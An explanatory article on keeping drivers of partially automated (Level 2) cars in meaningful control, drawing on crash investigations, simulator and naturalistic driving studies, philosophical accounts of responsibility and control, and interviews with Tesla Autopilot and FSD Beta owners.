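# Designing self-driving cars that keep drivers in control and aware, with requirements built on the driver's own experience

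## Who drives a partly automated car, and why attention fades

A partly automated car steers, holds its speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and stays responsible for what the car does. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. It is safe only if the driver catches the software's errors. The car signals some errors with a chime or a flashing icon, but it gives no warning of a silent failure, which the driver can catch only by watching.

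In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology put 24 drivers in a simulator on a two-lane rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, with slower traffic to overtake and oncoming cars to avoid. Once in every automated run, the car behaved as if it had failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered across the rider's path without any audible or visual warning. A driver who did not turn the wheel within moments hit the motorcycle. The participants had an advantage over ordinary motorists because the experimenters had told them that the system might cause a collision, and each run lasted under two minutes.

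A Tesla driver near Seattle had no such preparation in April 2024. He told a state trooper that he looked at his phone while the car drove, and the next thing he knew there was a bang. The car had accelerated into a motorcycle ahead and killed its 28-year-old rider. *Tesla that killed a motorcyclist near Seattle* (Krisher, 2024) reports that the driver thought he was using Autopilot, Tesla's simpler lane-keeping system, but the car's data recorder showed that the more capable "Full Self-Driving" was on. Tesla tells owners of both systems to be ready to take control at any time. Officers arrested the driver for "putting trust in the machine to drive for him". The police account does not explain why the software drove into the motorcycle.

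### Who steers, who watches, who responds

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. The definitions are long, but three questions capture most of what separates them.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who must respond when the system cannot cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Car does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver, at once |
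| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver, at once and perhaps without warning |
| 3, conditional automation | Car, under set conditions | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4, high automation | Car, under set conditions | Car | Car |
| 5, full automation | Car, everywhere | Car | Car |

A passenger could easily mistake Level 2 for Level 3, because the car may move down the road in exactly the same way. At Level 2 the driver must keep watching the road, while at Level 3 the driver may look away until the car requests a takeover. At Level 4 a car may not need a steering wheel. A level describes a system in use, so one car can be at Level 0 in a village and later at Level 2 on the motorway. A Level 2 system does not become a Level 3 system by driving well. Its safety record reflects both the software and the human supervising it, a point that Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle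 safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made to Krisher about Tesla's claims for its own system.

Psychologists also divide driving by how long each decision takes. In John Michon's 1985 scheme, the top layer is planning the trip, including whether to go, where, and by which road. The middle layer is choosing manoeuvres, such as overtaking or giving way, over a few seconds. The bottom layer is controlling the wheel and pedals, which a driver does continually and mostly without thinking. Level 2 systems take over most of the bottom layer, and newer systems also take over parts of the middle layer by changing lanes or making turns. The driver still plans the trip and must supervise both lower layers.

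This job is harder than it looks. Steering by hand forces a person to look at the road, which also tells them what they need to know for the middle layer, such as where the motorcycle is and how fast the gap is closing. A driver who isn't steering must gather the same knowledge with no immediate use for it.

### Why supervising is harder than driving

Vigilance fades first. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more of them after about half an hour. People also miss more hazards when hazards are rare. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash investigation *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites laboratory work in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the clips held a hazard, younger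 viewers needed about a quarter of a second to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older viewers a little under half a second. In a second experiment, only one clip in a hundred held a hazard, and viewers missed sudden, obvious ones 57% of the time. A supervising driver's situation is much closer to the second experiment, and hazards on the road are probably far rarer still.

Trust then grows, and reasonably so, because every uneventful mile is evidence that the system works, and a driver who learns from evidence will check less often. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers at a simulated flight task caught far fewer automation failures when the automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets approval rules for Level 2 systems, warns that better systems can lead drivers to supervise less.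 Overtrust, which is trust beyond what the system can do, seems to survive some contrary experience. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed regular users of three Level 2 systems. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, many of these users described having to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they should not have been.

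A driver who checks the road less often loses situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. A glance at the road quickly restores perception. Understanding and foresight take longer, because the driver has to watch other road users for a while to judge their speed and intentions. William Horrey and Christopher Wickens tested this in a simulator with people driving by hand. Hazards appeared about two and a half seconds before impact, and only after the driver had looked back up. Drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond, and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds and did not crash.

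Skill fades last and most slowly. Pilots and plant operators who seldom work by hand get worse at it, and the same should hold for drivers, although the case is weaker for them because most still do a good deal of their own driving. Level 2 drivers may sooner lose the narrower skill of knowing how their car behaves when it makes a mistake, because a reliable system gives them almost no chance to practise it.

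### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in 1983, before any such car existed, in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate because they think human operators are unreliable, yet leave them the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Operators must also judge whether a machine is working properly, even though it was installed because it does the job better than they do. The best systems may need the most spending on training because their operators rarely have to step in.

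All three apply to a crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free Level 2 mode struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Ford had designed the car's adaptive cruise control, which matches speed to the traffic ahead, not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. This was sensible, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. But it left the driver to recognise, at night and at motorway speed, that the vehicle ahead was not moving, a task the engineers had found too difficult. The training consisted largely of an owner's manual, which warned of limits in general terms but, NTSB found, never mentioned this one.

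The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds. The driver of a car ahead had seen it and changed lanes. In the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked at the road for about one second, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. The rest of the time he looked at the screen that showed his route. Neither he nor the car braked. The NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance on the automation, and named the system's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing cause.

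Airline pilots also supervise automation, but their very good safety record is weak evidence that Bainbridge was too gloomy, because they work under easier conditions than drivers. Pilots train for failures in simulators, work in pairs, and at cruising height often have minutes to understand a problem. A driver in traffic has a few seconds, acts alone, and may have had no training at all.

People also stare at navigation screens when they drive by hand, so a single crash cannot show that automation drew the driver's eyes away. Testing that would require comparing the same people driving with and without the system.

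### What drivers do with their eyes and hands

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 29 drivers around Boston. Each borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks between 2016 and 2019 and used it as their own. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel, and drivers chose when to switch it on. Analysts reviewed about 140 hours of video from motorway-type roads and marked each second when the driver was handling a phone, working the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar. Because Volvo updated the software twice during the study, the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of driving time spent on these activities.

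| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were cautious at first, doing less besides driving when Pilot Assist was on than when they drove manually, but by the second fortnight they did more. Group C, who drove far more, were busy with something else for about a third of their Pilot Assist time from the start. Hands-off driving was less consistent across the groups. Group A had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of Pilot Assist time in the first fortnight and 6.2% in the second, while group B almost never took both hands off.

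The striking rises in groups A and B call for caution because, as the last column shows, they rest on an hour or less of driving with the system. Group A's overall difference from manual driving in the second fortnight was also not statistically significant. There is much more data for group C, but its drivers had received an introduction that stressed the system's benefits. Drivers may also have switched Pilot Assist on in easy traffic, when they would have eaten anyway. Eating also doesn't necessarily mean looking away from the road. The trial supports the fairly modest claim that people do more side tasks while driving under Level 2 and that, for some of them, the habit takes a couple of weeks to form.

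In a second experiment, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. At that time the car judged attention only by sensing small turning forces on the wheel. It issued 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles, about half of them to drivers who did have a hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Video showed that around the time of each warning drivers looked away more and took both hands off the wheel more often than before, even though the drop in escalated warnings suggested they were improving. They had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. Pnina Gershon, who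 studies driver behaviour at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls such moves "check behaviors" in MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). They matter to any designer who hopes that driver monitoring will solve the problem.

Drivers do sometimes appear to catch the system's failures. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) gathered 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems, covering 364 drivers and 99 car models, and reviewed 749 of the more dangerous cases by eye. In 323 of these, the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323 cases (about 30%), the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on the video but missing, late or wrongly placed in the recorded signals. These look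 like silent failures that a driver caught, though the recordings do not show which component was at fault or what the carmaker's own software had detected. The recordings also include only cases where the driver took over, so they cannot be used to estimate how often drivers miss failures.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Nearly all the driving automation that a private buyer can get is Level 2. Some systems require hands on the wheel. Others, like Ford's BlueCruise, allow hands-free driving on mapped motorways. *Ford Says Hands-Free Driving Is Up 88%*, in Kelley Blue Book, cites Ford figures showing half a million more cars with BlueCruise in 2025 alone. Tesla's system also works on city streets, where there is more for a driver to miss. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, according to Tesla's own data, the system was engaged when a Model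 Y killed a teacher during a left turn. That does not establish that the software was to blame. Honda brought Level 3 to private drivers in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz did so in Germany in 2022, in both cases for slow motorway traffic. Level 4 cars carry passengers as taxis in some cities, but an Associated Press story in Newsday noted in March 2026 that no fully autonomous car was for sale to the American public.

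### The design problem

For most buyers, the car still needs a driver who can notice an unannounced error and correct it within seconds, but that driver has less and less reason to look. Better software makes fewer errors, but drivers then get less practice at handling them and expect them less, so the problem remains until the car needs no supervisor. Instruction also has limits, since the NTSB found evidence that the San Antonio driver understood what BlueCruise did and, broadly, what it could not do. The designer has to ask what the driver can see, know and do when the car steers towards the motorcycle, and build the car so that this is enough to correct the error.

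## Deciding what "in control" has to mean

The Ford driver in San Antonio had a working brake pedal and steering wheel, so by one definition he was in control until the car hit the Honda. By other definitions, he had lost control several seconds earlier or never quite had it. A design team has to choose a definition before it writes any requirements, because the same car can pass under one and fail under another.

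### A person able to grab the wheel

Lawmakers have usually accepted the ability to intervene as enough for control. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues find this idea in the Geneva (1949) and Vienna (1968) road traffic conventions, under which control means that one operator can directly steer what the vehicle does.

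American states took up the same idea when they began to regulate highly automated cars. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reviewed US policy documents and state laws from 2012 to 2018 and found two notions of control. One was "hands on the wheel", the manual ability to step in, and the other was control by design, the confidence that engineers have built and tested the system well enough for it to behave predictably. Illinois, Connecticut and Washington D.C. took the first approach, requiring a manual override and a licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over at any time. None of the three specified which tasks the driver had to perform, or under what conditions. California allowed a remote operator to stand in for the person in the car, and Florida dropped the requirement for a human driver. Some of these rules have probably changed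 since, but control still means at least a manual override and a driver ready to use it.

A tester can check this definition in an afternoon by seeing whether a driver's hands overpower the automation. An override also matters most in a partially automated car, because only the driver can correct a silent failure. But the definition doesn't cover whether the driver knows there is a reason to grab the wheel and has time to do it. American diplomats made a similar point in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve whatever the machine recommends may control every aspect of the weapon, but exercises little or no judgment.

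### What the driver knows and whom the driver sees

In 2016 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh set out a more demanding standard. He criticized ethicists for looking at self-driving cars from the outside, typically by asking whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone, and for neglecting how the situation appears to the person in the seat.

Coeckelbergh starts with two conditions that go back to Aristotle. People are responsible for what they do only if they control it and know what they are doing. He reads the knowledge condition broadly, so a driver must know the road and the traffic around the car as well as how to work the pedals. He adds a third condition, that the driver must perceive other road users as people to whom something is owed, because responsibility is always owed to someone. If somebody lies down on a dark, foggy road in a disguise that hides the human shape,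 a driver who sees no person there cannot act responsibly towards that person, and nobody can fairly expect it. These are conditions for responsibility, and control is only the first of them, but a design team can still use all three to define being fully in control, since it wants a driver who can answer for the car.

Coeckelbergh argues that automation weakens each condition by making the user experience the drive as a passenger, and passengers are not responsible for what the driver does. A passenger may know the accident statistics but does not know what the car is doing at this junction, has no practical need to attend to the surroundings, and gradually loses the skill of driving. Someone who has stopped engaging with the road also stops noticing the people on it, and the machine that replaces the driver cannot recognise anyone as a person. He points out that ordinary cars had already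 begun this disengagement. At 100 miles an hour nobody takes in much of the scene, and bodywork hides other drivers so well that we tend to see a car where there is a person.

He acknowledges that his argument assumes the car has taken over completely. In a partly automated car, the human can still do some of the perceiving and judging, but with less practice and attention. Some of the basis for responsibility therefore remains, though much of it may be lost. He also notes that other drivers might stay morally engaged, because people readily see cars as "cute" or "aggressive" and may treat a self-driving one as a "quasi-other", something close enough to a living being to deserve consideration. But the car cannot recognize them in return, and people may find it hard to tell what it is going to do.

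For partial automation, then, everything depends on how much attention and skill the driver keeps. Coeckelbergh, who reasoned from experience and ran no experiments, leaves that question open. The glance and distraction data from Boston and San Antonio fit what he expected about knowledge. Researchers would still have to interview and observe drivers to find out whether drivers also see a cyclist less as a person when supervising than when steering.

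His conditions also create a problem if ignorance cancels responsibility. The driver near Seattle who looked at his phone did not know what his car was doing, so he seems to have an excuse, and the less a driver looks, the better that excuse becomes. In his later paper *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), Coeckelbergh pays more attention to time and to other people. He asks who did what and when along a chain of software developers, the carmaker, the user and the regulator, and he argues that they owe reasons to the people their decisions affect. By then, a group of philosophers at Delft had built a definition of control around such chains.

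### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats used it without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined it with two necessary conditions. They took the outline from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended that process to include machines.

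Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, across many circumstances, including ones that have not yet come up. One example of failure is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because it was tracking the snow that most of the wolves stood in, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A car that avoided motorcyclists only because the riders in its training data wore bright jackets would have the same fault, and a good record on sunny days would not reveal it.

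"System" here includes the driver, the road and the traffic rules as well as the vehicle. So a car that cannot cope with cyclists may still satisfy the condition if road builders give cyclists a separate lane. For the same reason, the car needs no moral understanding of its own.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when he crashes but is still responsible because he chose to drink before driving. The same reasoning removes the excuse that Coeckelbergh's conditions seemed to give the driver with the phone, because he chose to look down while he still knew what he was doing.

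Tracing fails when one person has the understanding and another has the responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how this can happen with partly automated cars. The manufacturer knows the limits of the car and of human supervisors but shifts the responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. Drivers accept that they are responsible but overestimate the car or their own ability to retake control. Ford's case comes close to this pattern, because its manual left out the limit on braking for stationary vehicles.

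Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add an ordering of the "reasons" that a system should track, based on how closely each one bears on what the car does. The most immediate is an intention such as steering left now. Next comes the intention to overtake a tractor, then the plan to get home safely by seven. Further away are traffic laws and the values of a society, which belong to lawmakers and the public more than to the driver. The nearer part of the scale matches Michon's three layers of driving. More distant reasons are more complex, and they affect what the car does only through nearer ones.

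The ordering helps explain what went wrong in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path and killed the Tesla's driver. The car responded very well to his immediate intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time, but it did not respond to his more distant plan to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it could not recognise that he was not going to step in, so it never slowed down and pulled over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control.

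Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can look for. First, the makers should state where the car can operate, and where and how it ought to given the moral reasons at stake, and the car should stay within those bounds. Second, the driver and the software should have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits, because it is dangerous when the driver thinks the software is in charge while the software operates as if the driver is. Third, people should have the ability and authority their responsibility requires. Fourth, records should link what the car does to human decisions. Whoever makes a morally weighty choice should know at the time that they are making one, and investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to the choices behind it.

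For a car with a driver, the property with the most bite is the one about ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from the human-factors researcher Frank Flemisch, and it amounts to a double inequality:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over tasks they can do, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. A driver who has lost track of the traffic still has full authority over the car, but she no longer has the ability that authority requires.

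### One overtaking manoeuvre under the three definitions

Suppose the driver of a partially automated car has switched on automatic overtaking. The car comes up behind a tractor on a two-lane road and begins to pull out while a motorcycle is coming the other way. The table applies the three definitions to four ways the next few seconds might go.

| What happens | Able to grab the wheel | Coeckelbergh's three conditions | Meaningful human control |
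|---|---|---|---|
| The car misses the motorcycle. The driver sees it and steers back. | In control | In control | In control, through the driver |
| The car misses the motorcycle. The driver is reading the navigation screen, and they crash. | In control | Not in control: she did not know, and never saw the rider | Not in control: tracking fails, whatever tracing shows |
| The car detects the motorcycle and drops back. The driver is reading the screen throughout. | In control | Not in control | In control, if someone at the maker understands the system and answers for it |
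| The driver has not seen the motorcycle and steers out by hand. The car detects it and blocks her steering. | Not in control | Not in control | Arguably in control, on the same proviso |

All three definitions agree only when an attentive driver catches the error. Under the legal minimum, the crash in the second row counts as controlled, which is reason enough to require more than that minimum.

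Coeckelbergh and the Delft philosophers would judge the third row differently. Nobody is hurt, and the car does what the driver, the rider and the lawmaker would have wanted. But until the last moment, the driver is reading the same screen as in the second row and knows equally little. A team that judges by outcomes will record the third row as a success, although each such success gives her another reason to go on reading. Tracking by the software is therefore not enough in a car that still depends on the driver to catch what it misses, and Coeckelbergh's conditions need to hold as well.

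Real verdicts would also be less clear-cut than those in the table, because meaningful human control comes in degrees. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe an attempt to calculate the degree of control over a highly automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist on an urban road, weighing safety against arriving on time. The modellers could write equations for some of the links between human reasons and the car's behaviour, but had to rely on assumptions for many. They left the influence of society's values on acceptable risk out of the mathematics.

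### When driver, maker and lawmaker disagree

Tracking requires a system to follow the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open who those people are. For cars, they suggest that the system should always comply with traffic rules and sometimes with unwritten conventions that protect road users, but perhaps not with one driver's peculiar interpretation of those norms. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. By the same logic, a carmaker that deliberately tuned its cars to squeeze past cyclists, and was ready to answer for it, might meet both conditions, since they make a car answerable to someone but don't ensure that it behaves well.

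Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe two rules a car might use to settle such conflicts. The car ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then acts on the most immediate reason left. In their first example, Lucy is driving home by hand in thick fog, and her car swerves around a wreck she has not noticed, because driving straight on would defeat her plan of getting home safely. In the second, John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and wants to drive past. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue outranks his wish to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track, and that other rules could give the driver more freedom.

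The two rules can produce the wrong result even in a simple overtake. A driver who wants to give a cyclist more room may have to cross a solid centre line. Her intention conflicts with a traffic rule, which is a more distant reason, so the car would keep her in the lane. But that rule exists to prevent injury, which is a more distant reason still. The scheme produces a sensible result only if the designer tests the traffic rule against its purpose, and purposes are usually harder to program than line markings.

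A more serious worry is that people and cars on the road mostly disagree about facts. Lucy and her car both wanted to avoid the wreck, and the car happened to be right that there was one. If it had swerved around a wreck that wasn't there, towards a real pedestrian, Lucy would have needed to steer it back, and a car designed to overrule her would have prevented that. Tracking covers facts as well as reasons, so a car that sees phantom wrecks already fails the test, but this helps mainly after the event. The designer must decide beforehand whose input prevails when neither driver nor car can show the other to be wrong. A partially automated car has a human supervisor because its perception is unreliable, so the driver's input should prevail by default, except for hazards that the car has proved better at detecting than people are.

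### Whether control needs an act by the driver

A driver who watches the road for an hour without touching the wheel may still have been in control the whole time. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, control depends on how the process that produces an action would respond if the circumstances changed. If the driver would have noticed a motorcycle and steered to avoid it, then she was choosing to let the car carry on. Coeckelbergh could agree that she was in control, because the driver knows the situation and sees the people in it.

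The harder case is a car in which nobody is watching. In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell insisted that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can exercise control from a distance by deciding where and how a system will operate, provided they understand it well enough. They don't assume that existing procedures ensure this understanding, since a commander may sign every form and still have little idea what the weapon will do. Coeckelbergh is more doubtful. He asks whether it makes sense to speak of human supervisors when events move too fast for anyone to intervene, and whether society should use such systems.

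The dispute matters a great deal for a Level 4 taxi, but less for a partially automated car, which is designed to rely on the driver when the system fails without warning. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, the driver has to steer around it, whatever an engineer decided two years earlier. Good engineering makes such moments rarer, and a sensible choice of operating conditions makes them easier to handle, but someone in the car must still be able to act within seconds.

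Others in the chain do have a duty towards that driver. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that before pilots rely on a system, they ought to check that it will let them do what they may have to do. Since pilots can check only what others make visible, he and Santoni de Sio infer that designers must make this checking possible and not unreasonably hard. Ford's manual fell short of this on stationary vehicles.

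### Whether the standard can fail a design

A standard is little use to engineers if every car can meet it. Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automation, calls meaningful human control ill-defined. She would prefer to certify systems for the tasks they do better than humans, who make mistakes when working with automation. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, replies that a certifier is one of the people to whom a system's behaviour can be traced, so certification is already part of the concept. That is a fair answer about where certification belongs, but it doesn't define what a car must do to pass. Calvert, who has spent years developing the idea at Delft, concedes that it still lacks guidelines explicit enough to use in practice.

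Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the closest thing to a measurement, a scoring table for tracing that Calvert and others devised. Assessors score each person involved with the car from 0 to 5 on four aspects: exercising operational control, being involved in the system, understanding how the system works, and understanding their own moral responsibility for it. They take the highest score anyone reaches on each aspect, and the lowest of those four scores is the final result. A car that a driver can use manually or in automated mode scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final result was 2.

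The low score points to the right weakness, but the calculation is flawed. If an engineer scores 5 for understanding the system and 1 for feeling responsible, and a driver scores 1 and 5, the car gets a perfect score on both aspects because only the highest score on each counts. Tracing was meant to catch exactly this split between knowledge and responsibility. Assessors could fix the flaw by first taking each person's lower score, which is 1 for both, and then choosing the better person. The scores would still be judgements, and somebody would have to decide whether 2 is a fail.

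Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do give a test that a system can fail. A system that completely lacks any one of their four properties is not under meaningful human control, although having all four does not guarantee that it is. Their example is a car that needs constant supervision but has no sensors to check whether the driver is supervising, and whose maker advertises how well it drives itself. (They call it conditionally automated, but a car that needs constant supervision is at Level 2.) This car seems poorly designed on the ability property, but it does not lack the property completely, because an alert driver can still take over. They leave the question of how much of a property is enough to case-by-case analysis.

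A team can use this standard to reject a car that has no override, or one whose limits no one both understands and is responsible for. To reject a car for giving the driver slightly too little time, the team also has to put numbers into the inequality. In Horrey and Wickens's simulator, drivers who had just taken a long look away from the road used most of the available time responding. A maker that holds such a driver responsible for avoiding the crash is assigning more responsibility than the driver has ability, and in this case engineers can measure the shortfall.

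### Questions a specification must answer

1. Which errors does the car leave for the driver alone to catch, and on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather?
2. How many seconds does each of these errors allow, and can an ordinary driver who has just looked away notice it and correct it in that time?
3. What must the driver know about the car's next move and the people around it, and how will the driver come to know it?
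4. When the driver and the car steer differently, which of them prevails, and what evidence justifies each exception?
5. Where the driver's wishes, the maker's settings and the traffic rules conflict, which does the car follow, and who made that choice?
6. For every known limit of the system, who both understands it and accepts having to answer for it?
7. What does the car do if the driver does not act?
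8. What test result would lead the team to reject the design?

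## Finding out how drivers experience the car

A design team has to learn from drivers what they thought the car was about to do, whether they felt in charge of it, and why they looked away when they did. Coeckelbergh argued that responsibility depends on such things. They are harder to find out than how often the software misses a motorcycle, and every method distorts the answers in some way.

| Method | When to use it | What it costs | How it misleads |
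|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with owners | To discover habits and beliefs that build up over months | An hour or more per person, then transcription and coding | People forget their lapses or play them down, and volunteers are often fans |
| Ride-alongs and video | To see what people actually do on a trip | Many hours of viewing, and consent from everyone in the car | Drivers behave better when watched, and pictures don't give reasons |
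| Thinking aloud | To catch what a driver notices and expects at that moment | Little to record, a lot to analyse | Talking about the road keeps the mind on it |
| A hidden human driver | To try out a system that doesn't exist yet in real traffic | A modified car, safety approval and several staff per participant | A person drives differently from software, and less consistently |
| Repeated short questionnaires | To compare designs, or follow one driver over weeks | A minute or so each time | They record the feeling of control, and may remind people to pay attention |
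| Sense-of-agency measures | To compare how far people feel that they cause what the car does | Almost nothing for ratings, a laboratory for timing tests | Ratings and timing tests can disagree |

### What Tesla owners said

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a car on sale meets the Delft standard, using owners' own accounts. The team reused 99 of the 103 interviews that Sina Nordhoff had collected for a different project, leaving out four in German. The interviews were with users of Autopilot and of FSD Beta, the early-access version of "Full Self-Driving". Both are Level 2 systems. The interviews took place by video call and lasted 78 minutes on average. Owners worked through the questions on their own screens while the interviewer mostly listened, to influence them less.

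Tracking is the condition that a system responds to human reasons. To assess it, the researchers looked at four safety features, which were emergency braking, collision warnings, lane-keeping corrections and blind-spot monitoring. They asked whether each feature did what Tesla's website says it does, and whether the driver spoke of it with trust or as something that felt safe. They used software to find passages where related words, such as "emergency" and "braking", occurred close together, and then sorted these passages into four groups.

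| | Driver felt safe or trusted it | Driver felt unsafe or distrusted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Worked as Tesla describes** | Braked for a car ahead that the driver had not seen stopping | Braked hard for a car turning off some 200 metres ahead |
| **Did not work as described** | No cases | Braked for nothing, or would have driven over a piece of wood at motorway speed |

For lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring, more than 80% of the passages belonged in the top-left group. The passages on emergency braking and collision warnings were much more mixed.

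The group may be empty because drivers can report only the failures they noticed. Suryana and colleagues take it to mean that drivers never thought well of a feature when it failed. But a driver who missed a cyclist that the car also failed to detect would have told the interviewer that everything worked. These unnoticed failures matter most in a Level 2 car, and interviews cannot find them.

Interviews are much better at turning up things nobody thought to ask about. One owner, who has no sight on the right side, used the blind-spot display to avoid merging into other cars. Another had found that bright sunlight could stop a side camera from working. These remarks are alarming only when combined, because a driver may depend completely on a display whose camera sometimes fails. A design team would want to know whether the display makes such a failure obvious.

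Tracing requires somebody who understands the system and can be held responsible for it. The researchers assigned this role to the driver because Tesla's terms do, and they took their criteria from Tesla's instructions to users. The numbers below show how many drivers raised each theme, and one driver could raise several.

| Criterion | What drivers described | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping both hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
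| | One hand | 13 |
| | It depends on which system is on | 16 |
| Staying alert | Watching the surroundings | 17 |
| | Alertness on motorways in particular | 7 |
| | It depends on which system is on | 26 |
| Being ready to correct the car | Readiness at the wheel | 19 |
| | Readiness at the pedals | 10 |
| | It depends on which system is on | 28 |
| Accepting responsibility | Agreed that it was theirs | 19 |

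How closely drivers said they watched the car depended on the system. They watched FSD Beta closely because they expected it to do something stupid, and relaxed with Autopilot because it rarely had. One described being "hyper aware" with FSD Beta and "not so much" with Autopilot. Another had let their guard down on Autopilot and was "enjoying the ride". Some rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough to register on the sensor, and one would "jiggle the wheel" whenever a prompt came up. A few said automation made them more attentive, because without small steering corrections to make, they looked further down the road and checked their mirrors more. That may well be true of some drivers, but an inattentive driver might sincerely believe the same thing.

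The owners sounded firm that they were responsible. One said the fault would be their own, not Tesla's. Another expected to "lose in court" after blaming Autopilot for a crash, and kept both hands on the wheel mostly to avoid being penalised. The researchers had meant this criterion to capture moral awareness, but an answer like the second is about legal liability, and drivers can know they are liable without feeling any duty to watch the road. The analysis also dropped any theme that fewer than five drivers raised, so the results would have left out three or four people who rejected responsibility.

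Suryana and colleagues conclude that Autopilot and FSD Beta do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control. Tracking failed in glare, in bad weather, on roads with worn markings, and when a feature worked as specified but alarmed the driver. Tracing failed because drivers followed the instructions selectively and were least prepared to step in when they felt most confident.

The verdict is probably right, but any Level 2 car would find it hard to avoid, because no sensor works in all weather and no large group of drivers keeps both hands on the wheel. The criteria also measure whether drivers obey Tesla's rules, which is only loosely related to whether they can catch an error. A driver who watches the road with one hand on the wheel counts as a lapse. Nobody interviewed Tesla's engineers, although tracing can lead to a designer as well as to a driver. A team can learn from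 the pattern of the failures, above all that drivers became less ready as their trust grew.

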